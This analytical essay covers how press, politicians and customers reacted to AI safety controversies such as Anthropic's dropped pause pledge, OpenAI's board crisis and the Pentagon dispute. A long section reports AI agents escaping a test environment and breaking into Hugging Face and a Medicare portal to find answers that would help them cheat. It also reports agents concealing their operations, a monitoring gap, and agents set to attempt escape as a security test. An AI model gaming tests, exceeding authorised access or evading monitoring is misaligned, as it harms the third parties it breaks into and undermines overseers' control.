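Critics argue that Anthropic attracted staff, customers and goodwill partly by promising to stop if it could not make its models safe, then withdrew the promise as its models approached the levels at which keeping it would require sacrifices. On this view, people can infer very little from a commitment that a company keeps only while doing so is easy. Zvi Mowshowitz made a version of this argument in February, and Karnofsky's admission about the impression people had formed supports it.

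Anthropic's defenders think the old pledge was already doing harm. Williams and Freund point out that if reaching a threshold triggers a pause that hurts the developer, the developer has a reason to decide that its model has not reached the threshold. They think Anthropic's best option was to drop the pledge and explain why. Keeping it would have meant either pausing and falling behind competitors, or using the escape clause, which would have tempted Anthropic to play down the risk it was adding. They began with a rather negative view of the rewrite and became more positive as they studied it.

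Anthropic's pledge was always conditional, as its defenders say, but the company widened the escape clause well before 2026. In 2023 the clause applied only to an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended it to cases where another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Most people who relied on the pledge had probably never read the clause.

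Both readings can be partly right, since Anthropic weakened a promise that people had relied on, and the new policy is more honest about what the company will do. The defence is less convincing about what Anthropic could have promised instead. Williams and Freund suggest two commitments that don't depend on what competitors do: minimum spending on its safety goals, or board approval before it deploys models above a certain level of capability.

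This disagreement makes punishment less likely because a reputation suffers only as far as people take an act as evidence of bad character. Imagine a customer who is 70% confident that a developer is trustworthy. Suppose that 80% of untrustworthy developers would drop a pledge like this one, and that 50% of trustworthy ones would too, because the pledge had become unworkable. After the rewrite, the customer's confidence should be:

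(0.7 × 0.5) ÷ (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 59%

Now suppose the customer thinks that only 5% of trustworthy developers would do it:

(0.7 × 0.05) ÷ (0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 13%

All these percentages are invented. The act is the same in both cases, but a customer can more easily believe that a decent company might have done it when respectable analysts defend the policy. A customer who has no time to study the argument may reasonably keep their existing opinion.

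A customer who does lose trust in Anthropic also has no obvious alternative. OpenAI's framework has allowed it to relax safeguards in response to competitors since April 2025, so switching to OpenAI would not get the customer a firmer promise. Someone who dislikes a chatbot's pictures, by contrast, can switch to one that draws better ones. Williams and Freund worry that other developers will use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, which would leave customers with even less choice.

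### Safety researchers and the delay of November 2026

The audience that cared most about the pledge turned against Anthropic later in the year. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the company, resigned in September and wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, described Anthropic as losing the allies that had helped to make it. In November a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's San Francisco office on the day its shares began trading.

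At most part of this was a delayed penalty for the rewrite. The protesters wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which developers use AI models to build more capable successors. The lost pledge may have made safety researchers less willing to give Anthropic the benefit of the doubt, but they objected mainly to what the company was building.

Their opinion still matters somewhat because Anthropic recruits from the same circles. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) claims that job candidates already push the industry towards safer practices. When someone joins because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in it. He has an obvious interest in believing this. If he is right, though, researchers who refuse to join a company over a broken promise could hurt it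 more than many ordinary users could.

In the same essay, published on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and said that no incident had prompted the decision. The delay weakens one argument for dropping the pledge. Semafor had reported in February that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind doubted that any company could slow down alone without regulation, but nine months later Anthropic was doing so. However, a six-week delay is much easier to sustain than an open-ended pause, and Anthropic could choose when to delay.

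Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). We can learn almost nothing about that rise from an event study, because the shares had been trading for less than two weeks, too short a time to estimate how they normally move with the market. Unconfirmed rumours had also spread over the weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of defeating encryption, so investors may have been buying because they expected a remarkable model.

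When the shares were listed eleven days earlier, Amodei had also promised that Anthropic would pace its training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). This sounds much like the pledge the company had dropped in February, but it includes no threshold or test, so an outsider would find it even harder to show that Anthropic had broken it.

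## Governance disputes that reached a mass audience

Unlike the arguments over capability thresholds, three disputes about how AI companies are run reached a mass audience, although no product had injured anyone. OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and took him back within days. In May 2024, OpenAI lost the leaders of its long-term safety team in the same week that it fell out with the actress Scarlett Johansson. In February 2026, the US government blacklisted Anthropic. Each dispute involved a real safety question, but most of the audience was interested in something else.

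### Five days without Sam Altman

The board removed Altman on Friday 17 November 2023 because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", as quoted in TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman’s Removal*. The directors gave no example. IT World Canada's *Altman out at OpenAI; Murati appointed interim CEO* reports that they added that OpenAI's structure was meant to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people, "benefits all humanity". The board did not say that Altman had done anything dangerous, though readers could take the remark about OpenAI's structure as a hint about safety.

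Reporters had to guess at the rest. The Information reported a split over AI safety among OpenAI's leaders more than five hours after its first story on the firing, according to the timestamps in its *OpenAI’s PR Challenge*, and said only that the split "could explain" the firing. By the next day, the coverage was about investors plotting to restore Altman (Forbes, carried by AllSides, 2023). Fortune (2023) compared him to Steve Jobs, who left Apple in 1985. CJR's *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (2023) likened the affair to an episode of the TV comedy *Silicon Valley*.

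Altman's firing produced the year's largest burst of cable news coverage about him or OpenAI, according to The GDELT Project's *Tracking Media Coverage Of OpenAI On TV News Over The Past Year*. The GDELT Project's *OpenAI Has Faded From Television News* (2024) shows that the company had largely disappeared from television news by the following April.

The power struggle tested OpenAI's main internal safeguard, a board with a duty to humanity that was supposed to be able to overrule a popular chief executive. Most of the staff were prepared to quit unless Altman returned, and he did within five days. In this respect the drama informed people well, because it showed them that the board could not overrule him.

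People learned much less about why the board had acted, because newspapers could not explain concerns that the directors would not describe. Emmett Shear, the second of two interim chief executives that week, threatened to resign unless the directors showed him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. In *OpenAI #12*, Zvi discusses a later Wall Street Journal account that said much of the board's information came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer and first interim chief executive, and that the directors felt unable to reveal this.

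The gap did some harm. Platformer's *OpenAI loses its voice*, written six months later, argues that people wrongly blamed AI safety work for the firing, that many then disparaged it, and that OpenAI made it a lower priority after Altman returned. This is one journalist's reading, and the company might have cut back safety work anyway. The evidence about the board is clearer. In April 2026 Tech Brew, summarising a New Yorker investigation, reported that Altman's allies now filled the board and that an independent inquiry into the allegations against him had not produced a written report.

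### Four stories about OpenAI in one week

The events of May 2024 allow a closer comparison, because several stories about the same company were competing for the same reporters.

OpenAI formed its "superalignment" team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI much more capable than people, and promised it 20% of the company's computing power. On 14 May 2024 Ilya Sutskever, who led the team with Jan Leike, announced he was leaving. Leike also left, and on 17 May he said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The same day, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold its work into other research (Goldman, 2024).

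Then Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements that forbade them from ever criticising the company or admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose all their vested equity (shares they had already earned), which was probably worth millions of dollars.

On Monday 20 May, Johansson said that she had declined Altman's request to voice ChatGPT, and that OpenAI had then released a voice called Sky which her closest friends could not tell from her own. Altman had encouraged the comparison by posting the title of *Her*, a film in which Johansson plays an AI assistant. OpenAI denied that it had meant to imitate her.

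Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the safety team never received the computing power OpenAI had promised it. According to unnamed people familiar with the team, whose account Quartz summarised, leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips, and its share never came close to 20%.

There is no good count of articles on each story, but editors' rankings give a fair idea of their relative coverage. On 21 May the voice dispute was the top story on Mediagazer (2024), a site that ranks media news, which listed Us Weekly, Fox News and Reuters among the outlets discussing it. The AI Daily Brief's *The Scarlett Johansson-OpenAI Debacle* (2024) put Johansson first of five stories that day and the end of the safety team fifth. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents. Its *Scarlett Johansson Invited to Testify on OpenAI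 Voice Controversy* (2024) lists dozens of articles, many from Finland, Taiwan and China.

Those rankings slightly favor the voice story, because it was a day old and the news of the team's end was four days old. The report on the computing promise is a fairer comparison, since it came out the morning after Johansson's statement. Ride Home Media's *Techmeme Ride Home*, a daily technology podcast, introduced that day's episode by saying there were only two stories, Microsoft's new computers and Johansson. Even Transformer, the AI policy newsletter that had angrily criticized Google over its missing system card, put the computing promise after the exit agreements that week and introduced it as "one more controversy, just for fun".

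Johansson's complaint probably led some people to learn about the safety team, mostly those whose news source was already interested in AI safety. Platformer's article opens with her complaint and goes on to the resignations, the exit agreements and the 20% promise. Its writer suggested that her experience might not have been the most important event of the week. In Fox News' newsletter *Scarlett Johansson's AI accusation*, by contrast, the next two items were about a Chinese humanoid robot and the rise of the chipmaker Nvidia.

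### What OpenAI changed, and what it left alone

A credible legal threat from Johansson seems the most likely reason OpenAI withdrew its Sky voice. Users had noticed the resemblance when Sky first appeared in September 2023, but OpenAI kept the voice for eight months. Then OpenAI demonstrated a new version of it, and Johansson hired lawyers, who wrote two letters asking exactly how the company had made it. Public comment on the demonstration may have added to the pressure. Press coverage of Johansson's complaint cannot have prompted the withdrawal, because OpenAI announced it on Sunday night, the day before she spoke out.

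The exit agreements fit the usual idea of press pressure better. Altman apologised on the Saturday. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes him as saying that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity and that he "did not know this was happening". Vox then obtained documents containing the threat, some of which Altman had signed, according to Gizmodo. By Thursday OpenAI was telling former employees that it would not cancel their equity and was releasing most of them from the ban on criticism. It kept the ban only in agreements where it had also promised not to criticise the employee.

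That story spread mainly because of the money involved, but the change also mattered for safety, because a lifelong ban on criticism would keep former staff from telling anyone about a broken promise.

OpenAI did not make good on its promise to give the team a fifth of its computing power. According to Tech Brew's summary of the New Yorker investigation, the team received about 1% to 2%, some of it on the company's oldest hardware. Altman told the magazine that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", a much weaker commitment than the original pledge.

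OpenAI's one possible defence was that less than a year of the pledge's four-year term had passed. It gave up that defence when it dissolved the team.

| Story | Who could press a claim | What a remedy would cost OpenAI | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| The voice | Johansson, through her lawyers | One of ChatGPT's five voices | Withdrew it |
| Exit agreements | Former staff with equity at stake | Some emails and new paperwork | Dropped the threat and released most former staff |
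| End of the safety team | Nobody, since its leaders had resigned | A new team and new leaders | Moved the remaining staff to other teams |
| Computing promise | Nobody, once the team was gone | Up to a fifth of a scarce resource | Nothing visible |

OpenAI gave way when someone had a claim against it and the remedy demanded little, so prominence alone doesn't explain these results. Neither condition held for the promise that mattered most to long-term safety. Stating an exact figure did not ensure that OpenAI kept that promise, just as setting a deadline did not ensure that xAI met it. In OpenAI's case, only the company could see how it was dividing up its chips, so outsiders depended on anonymous sources.

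The main consequence of OpenAI's neglect of safety was that staff left. By late August eight more people had gone, including the cofounder John Schulman, according to Fortune (2024). Their departures may have hurt the company's research, although each of them could have had other reasons to leave. Politicians focused instead on the dispute over Johansson's voice. In June Nancy Mace, a Republican member of Congress, invited Johansson to testify about AI imitations of her. The Hill ran the story under its "In The Know" heading.

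### Anthropic's clash with the Pentagon

The third dispute is unusual because the government penalised a developer for keeping a safety limit. Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth about $200 million but refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company a deadline in late February 2026 to drop those conditions.

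Anthropic refused, and on Friday 27 February the Trump administration ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. The Defense Department formally designated the company a supply chain risk on 4 March, which bars the department's contractors from using Claude in their operations, according to Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The government usually reserves this measure for companies from hostile countries, such as China's Huawei, as AFP's *Can Anthropic survive taking on Trump's Pentagon?* (2026) noted.

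Fortune (2026) reported that the contract was only about 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue. The larger risk was that any company doing business with the military might have to stop using Claude altogether. Anthropic brought two lawsuits, according to *Anthropic just sued the Pentagon* (Minevich, 2026). *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* cites a report that the legal battle was still going on in mid-April.

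The dispute made such a good story because it had a small company, an angry government and a question about who would survive, as AFP's headline shows. CFR's *Anthropic and Pentagon Clash*, a general morning briefing on world news, led with the refusal. Many consumers took Anthropic's side, and Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reported that Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States that weekend.

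In this dispute, the drama and the safety question were closely linked. Anyone can understand a machine that decides whom to kill, or a government that spies on its citizens, without knowing what a capability threshold is. An Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that the dispute was also making people ask whether chatbots were good enough for war at all. That question about the technology might never have reached the front pages without the dispute.

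Other questions did get lost when the dispute became a story about a brave or disloyal company. Schneier argues in *Don’t Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* that the disagreement over terms was ordinary bargaining between buyer and seller until the government went beyond cancelling contracts. If he is right, the more useful debate is whether Congress should set limits on military AI, so that those limits don't depend on which company wins a contract.

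The dispute also overshadowed Anthropic's decision that same week to drop its pledge to pause. Digiday's *How Anthropic’s Pentagon refusal is paying off in downloads* concluded that the public was responding to "the fight it can see". The dropped pledge had made the news, but people who rewarded Anthropic for its firmness may well not have known about it.

OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the blacklisting. According to Bulldog Reporter (2026), a public relations firm's site, Altman called the announcement "opportunistic and sloppy", and media pressure led OpenAI to tighten the contract. If that account is accurate, attention to the clash improved a safeguard at a company that was not the original target of that attention.

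### What the public made of it

Polls show that interest in the dispute was widespread but shallow, at least at first. *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026), a Morning Consult poll for the technology policy think tank ITIF, surveyed 1,976 American adults on 25 February. Only 12% had heard "a lot" about the dispute, and 56% had heard little or nothing. Awareness surely rose after the blacklisting two days later, but the story then competed for attention with the war that began on 28 February, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran.

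People had firm views on the underlying question whether or not they had followed the news. In the same survey, 79% wanted a human to make the final decision before any use of lethal force, and 75% thought AI was not yet reliable enough to make life-or-death military decisions without human oversight. Democrats and Republicans gave nearly identical answers. They agreed much less when pollsters asked about companies, and least when pollsters named the two sides. The other two surveys here are an Economist poll by YouGov (2026) and Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026).

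| What people supported | Pollster and date | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human making the final decision on lethal force | Morning Consult, 25 February | 81% | 81% | 0 points |
| Letting AI companies ban uses such as autonomous weapons | Morning Consult, 25 February | 58% | 43% | 15 points |
| Letting AI companies restrict military use | YouGov, 6–9 March | 64% | 24% | 40 points |
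| Anthropic's position over Hegseth's | Change Research, 8–12 March | 78% | 14% | 64 points |

The first two rows come from the same people on the same day, so the wording of the question must account for the difference between them. The last two come from polls taken only days apart, and naming Hegseth probably explains much of the jump between them. The jump from 15 points to 40 is harder to interpret. The blacklisting may have turned Republicans against Anthropic, but the questions also differed. Morning Consult mentioned surveillance and autonomous weapons, while YouGov asked about military use in general.

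In the Change Research survey, 47% of voters sided with Anthropic and 31% with Hegseth. The pollsters described the dispute before asking, so these figures measure reactions to a short summary and are weak evidence of what voters had learned from the news.

A later poll suggests that the party divide depends on how the question is framed. In May, Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) described Anthropic's two limits and the blacklisting without naming Hegseth or Trump, and asked people what they thought about AI in war. The pollsters found praise for the refusal across party lines. Attention to the clash could therefore have made agreement on military AI look weaker than it was, because questions about the dispute were also questions about the Trump administration.

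The Pentagon dispute made Anthropic better known. Public awareness of the company had been "vanishingly low", according to The Washington Post's *Anthropic’s fight with the Pentagon made Claude hugely popular*. *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?* (Alvarez, Clark and Halsey, 2026) found that in mid-March 47% of registered voters had heard of Anthropic, compared with 74% for OpenAI. Not all of that recognition came from the dispute, because Anthropic had also advertised during the Super Bowl in February. Only 15% had heard of xAI, two months after Grok flooded X with images of undressed people, though many more presumably knew the names Grok and Musk.

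## AI agents that broke into real systems in 2026

Since 2023, OpenAI's safety framework had listed hacking and autonomous action by AI models among the risks to test for. In the summer of 2026, AI agents (models that work through long tasks using tools such as a web browser) broke into computers without permission. Audience reactions to warnings about this danger can therefore be compared with reactions once it had victims.

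### Hugging Face, Medicare and the visa forms

Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their closed test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its data-processing systems and downloaded four private code repositories (Avcioglu, 2026, *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*). OpenAI had lowered the models' safeguards for the test. OpenAI said the models were looking for secret information that would help them cheat (KTVU, *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*).

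On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it but did not yet know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face the next day and said publicly on 21 July that its models were behind the attack.

A smaller intrusion had already happened in Australia. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and texts that the government released in November to reconstruct what happened next. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12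 August, but did not email Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, until 10 September, 83 days after the intrusion. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and the prime minister's office heard about the intrusion nine days later.

Two other developers, Anthropic and Meta, said that their systems had hacked into places they shouldn't have, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). In October Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form. The department had processed none of them.

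### The warnings beforehand

OpenAI had described a harmless version of this behaviour almost two years earlier. Its system card for the o1 models, published in September 2024, reported that during a hacking test a model went beyond the machine it was supposed to attack and took the answer from the system hosting the test. OpenAI considered this benign, but also an example of a model gaining extra access to reach a goal. It released the first o1 models the same day as the card, and the passage seems to have interested mainly people who already followed AI safety.

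The agents at Hugging Face were also trying to get test answers from a place they weren't supposed to access. The earlier model had stayed inside OpenAI's own equipment, so there was nobody outside the company to complain.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) records more urgent warnings in May, when agents were using internal software to communicate with one another in unexpected ways, and in early July, when agents caused an outage. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the report describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

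An independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, later found another incident, in which OpenAI's agents took over two Hugging Face user accounts and appeared to probe the company's servers from 13 May, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the 13 May event, but researchers thought the probing went further than its report had described.

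OpenAI also admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. A safety framework is meant to prevent this kind of neglect, but OpenAI faced no public backlash for it while nothing had gone wrong. If OpenAI had announced the gap in June, the news would probably have reached about as many people as news of a late system card. The admission came in August, when there was already a victim, and it became evidence for prosecutors and senators.

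### Press and politicians

The press covered the intrusion as a story about AI going rogue. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objected that this framing shifts some of the blame away from OpenAI, when people had decided to switch the safeguards off. Cools has a good point, but Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University was also right to find the agents' independence alarming. A developer can be responsible for what its agents do even if nobody there intended it. The framing did not protect OpenAI for long.

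State attorneys general were the first American officials to act together. By 3 August, 13 days after OpenAI identified itself as the company involved, 15 of them had warned Altman to preserve evidence (Mack, 2026, *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*).

Two senators wrote to Altman on 9 September, seven weeks after the disclosure. Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an inquiry and cited "new, disturbing evidence", according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote in response to new press reporting on how the agents had concealed their operations, according to his office's *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman* (2026). OpenAI had published a technical report two weeks before the letters. The letters suggest that journalists' retelling of a technical account as a story mattered at least as much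 as the original admission.

Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September. Altman declined to attend, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). Hawley proposed the rule "if you break it, you pay for it" for AI developers. Senators disagreed about whether slowing development would help China.

The Federal Trade Commission took the first steps in its investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic before OpenAI's July disclosure, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. The investigation, which became public on 30 September, therefore did not begin as a response to the Hugging Face incident, though the incidents probably sped it up. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reported that in October the agency subpoenaed both companies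 for documents about security incidents, safeguards and marketing.

This inquiry could cover broken safety promises as well as break-ins. The National Law Review's *Rogue AI Agents Probed* says the likely legal basis is the ban on unfair or deceptive practices, which a developer might breach by publicly exaggerating how well its safeguards work. The FTC would not need a new AI law to bring such a case.

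### The hearing in Sydney

Australia reacted mostly to OpenAI's silence. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by the delay in alerting the government. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, began his appearance before a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October with an apology, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Kwon said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone, but had learned that it was better to inform people early with partial information.

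Critics had also complained about a delay when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a system card, and 60 parliamentarians signed a letter five months later. OpenAI's delay brought a senior executive from the United States within two weeks of the prime minister's announcement. OpenAI had kept information from the organisation its agent had broken into, rather than from the public in general, as Google had. Medicare is also a trusted institution in Australia, so a story about its computers needed little explanation.

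OpenAI had by then told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The week before the hearing, the company said it was spending over $500,000 a day on computing to look for more incidents. Kwon told the inquiry that the share of OpenAI's computing power used for improving alignment, or making models act as people intend, had risen to a "low double-digit percentage". That may be the closest OpenAI has come to the fifth of its computing power it promised its safety team in 2023, but the two figures may not cover the same work, and outsiders can't check either of them.

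He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not emailed. If the public reacts severely every time a company admits an incident, companies have some reason to search less thoroughly or stay quiet about what they find. Australia was considering compulsory reporting of such incidents, which would reduce that incentive if the penalty for hiding one were worse than the consequences of admitting it. The government had also set up a taskforce and planned AI safety legislation for 2027, and the breach strengthened its case for the law.

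The Medicare breach's effect on public opinion is harder to judge. A JWS Research survey found that 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity, but it dates from August, before the public knew about the breach.

### What OpenAI chose and what outsiders imposed

OpenAI itself chose the measures that most interrupted its work. Its second training pause in three months began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. The first pause had followed the Hugging Face disclosure.

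The September pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI restarted training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, so for three weeks the public could easily have believed training was still paused.

OpenAI used the time to have teams of agents try to escape from its restricted systems, and it repaired the weaknesses they found. In October, METR and Redwood Research, which had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, reported a flaw that could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

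At the end of September, OpenAI also delayed its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. The agents at Hugging Face had shown the same fault, so the delay is the clearest sign that the incidents changed OpenAI's commercial plans. The company still launched GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model for routine office work, in October.

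No law required these decisions, but they were made under pressure. By the September pause, OpenAI was facing a Senate inquiry and questions from many states. It also had its own reasons to stop, because agents had damaged its internal systems and another intrusion could have brought further lawsuits. Nobody outside the company can say how much each reason mattered.

The White House asked for much less. On 29 September AI companies signed a voluntary accord in which they promised to set up safety systems against major risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. The meeting produced no movement towards new rules. Days earlier President Trump had said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Some people in the industry wanted more regulation than the government did. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had by then called for a slowdown, and employees of AI companies had written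 an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier".

The administration became firmer ten days later, after Anthropic reported the visa applications. Its new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, declared that companies must report and fix such incidents. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) broke the story in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. As Aydogan (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, the statement named no penalty for a company that fails to report. The requirement is therefore only a little stronger than the accord.

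Courts could impose serious consequences. On 29 September an advocacy group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI, seeking an order to bar its agents from accessing other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". Hugging Face had a more obvious grievance than the group, but its chief executive said he strongly believed OpenAI had meant no harm.

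California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging unfair competition and a public nuisance. The state says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, misled the public about safety and discouraged staff from speaking up. Attorney General Rob Bonta had unusual leverage. In 2025 he had approved OpenAI's restructuring under a binding agreement that included security commitments, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico report. As KPBS describes the lawsuit, though, its claims rest on general law, not that agreement.

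At the beginning of December, none of these cases was known to have produced a fine, damages or a court order against OpenAI.

### Why OpenAI drew more attention than its rivals

OpenAI complained that California had singled it out over a problem every major developer had found. The incidents differ in several ways that could explain the unequal treatment.

| Incident | Victim | How it came out | Main official reaction |
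|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | A private company | The victim announced it, then OpenAI identified itself | Letters from 15 states, a Senate hearing, California's lawsuit |
| OpenAI agent at Medicare | The Australian government | OpenAI emailed the agency, then the prime minister told the public | A parliamentary hearing and a taskforce |
| Anthropic models in hacking tests | Outside organisations | Anthropic disclosed it after the Hugging Face case | Part of the FTC's inquiry |
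| Anthropic model and the visa forms | The US government | Anthropic told the State Department | A reporting requirement for all developers |

The Hugging Face case became the best known partly because it was the first to become public. The Medicare case happened earlier but came out later, and it still dominated Australian headlines. It was the first incident of its kind in Australia, so public attention may depend on the order in which people in each country hear about the cases. Anthropic's break-ins were not the first to come out, and most readers had little connection to them.

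The scale of its incidents also counts against OpenAI. Altman called the Hugging Face incident the most serious example of unexpected behaviour the company had seen, and no rival is known to have notified close to 100 organisations. But a company that runs and reviews more tests will find more incidents. Suppose, using invented numbers, that OpenAI finds 100 incidents in three billion test runs and a competitor finds 10 in 300 million. Both have one incident per 30 million runs, although OpenAI's total is ten times as high. OpenAI has said it searched billions of runs, and Anthropic has said it searched hundreds of millions of transcripts, so their totals are not directly comparable.

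Whether the victim is a government agency seems to affect who responds and how fast. Leaving twenty visa forms unprocessed did much less damage than the attack on Hugging Face, but the White House task force acted the day after the State Department heard about the forms. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) described this as the task force's first "action". The task force was also new, so it may have acted quickly partly because officials were looking for something to do. OpenAI's agents had searched federal websites that summer, but the company's disclosure of this in September did not prompt a similar order.

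Anthropic may have gained from reporting its own cases. OpenAI acknowledged some of its incidents only after outsiders had published them, and California accuses it of stonewalling. But both companies received FTC subpoenas, and self-reporting wasn't the only difference between them, because most of the lawsuits over chatbots and suicide already concerned OpenAI. A group of states sued OpenAI in October over both the agents' hacking and harm to children, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). A prosecutor who is already preparing one case against a company can add a second complaint with little extra work.

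Scale and delay together explain most of OpenAI's extra trouble, much more than order alone does. The company's earlier record probably made both the scale and the delay more damaging.

### OpenAI's revenue during the incidents

OpenAI's sales rose throughout these incidents. The Business Times reported in August that the company's revenue run rate had passed $40 billion. On 29 September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, citing unnamed sources, that its annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. Business customers had the most obvious reason to worry about agents that break into computers, yet Mills reported that sales to them had more than doubled since July.

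The second figure needs caution. OpenAI's revenue for the whole third quarter was $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), which also relied on an unnamed source. If the annual rate had climbed steadily from $40 billion in mid-August to $70 billion in late September, OpenAI would have earned roughly $3.5 billion in August and $5.1 billion in September. That leaves very little for July:

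10 − 3.5 − 5.1 = $1.4 billion

But the company was already earning about $2.2 billion a month in the second quarter. Either most of the jump came at the very end of September, or the recurring figure includes contracted revenue that OpenAI had not yet earned.

Even the lower figure rules out a mass departure of customers. Quarterly revenue grew by nearly 50%, and the number of paying ChatGPT users rose slightly to about 100 million, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). The $500,000 a day that OpenAI was spending on computing for its review is less than 0.5% of its average daily revenue that quarter.

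As a rough comparison, Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47% in the same quarter, after more than 140% in the one before, so OpenAI was gaining on its main rival during the worst months of the scandal. If customers had been leaving OpenAI for a company they considered safer, Anthropic would probably have been gaining on OpenAI instead. But OpenAI had also cut prices and released new models, and Anthropic had incidents of its own. These figures therefore can't show whether the scandal slowed OpenAI's growth, which might have reached 60% without it.

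There is one weak sign that investors may have penalized OpenAI. In September Bloomberg reported that the company was seeking to raise money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and by November the figure was $1.25 trillion, 11% lower. OpenAI had also postponed its stock market listing until 2027. But its operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter could explain the lower valuation on its own. Some business customers who lost trust in July may still be tied to contracts that end in 2027.

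## What large samples of incidents and opinion surveys show

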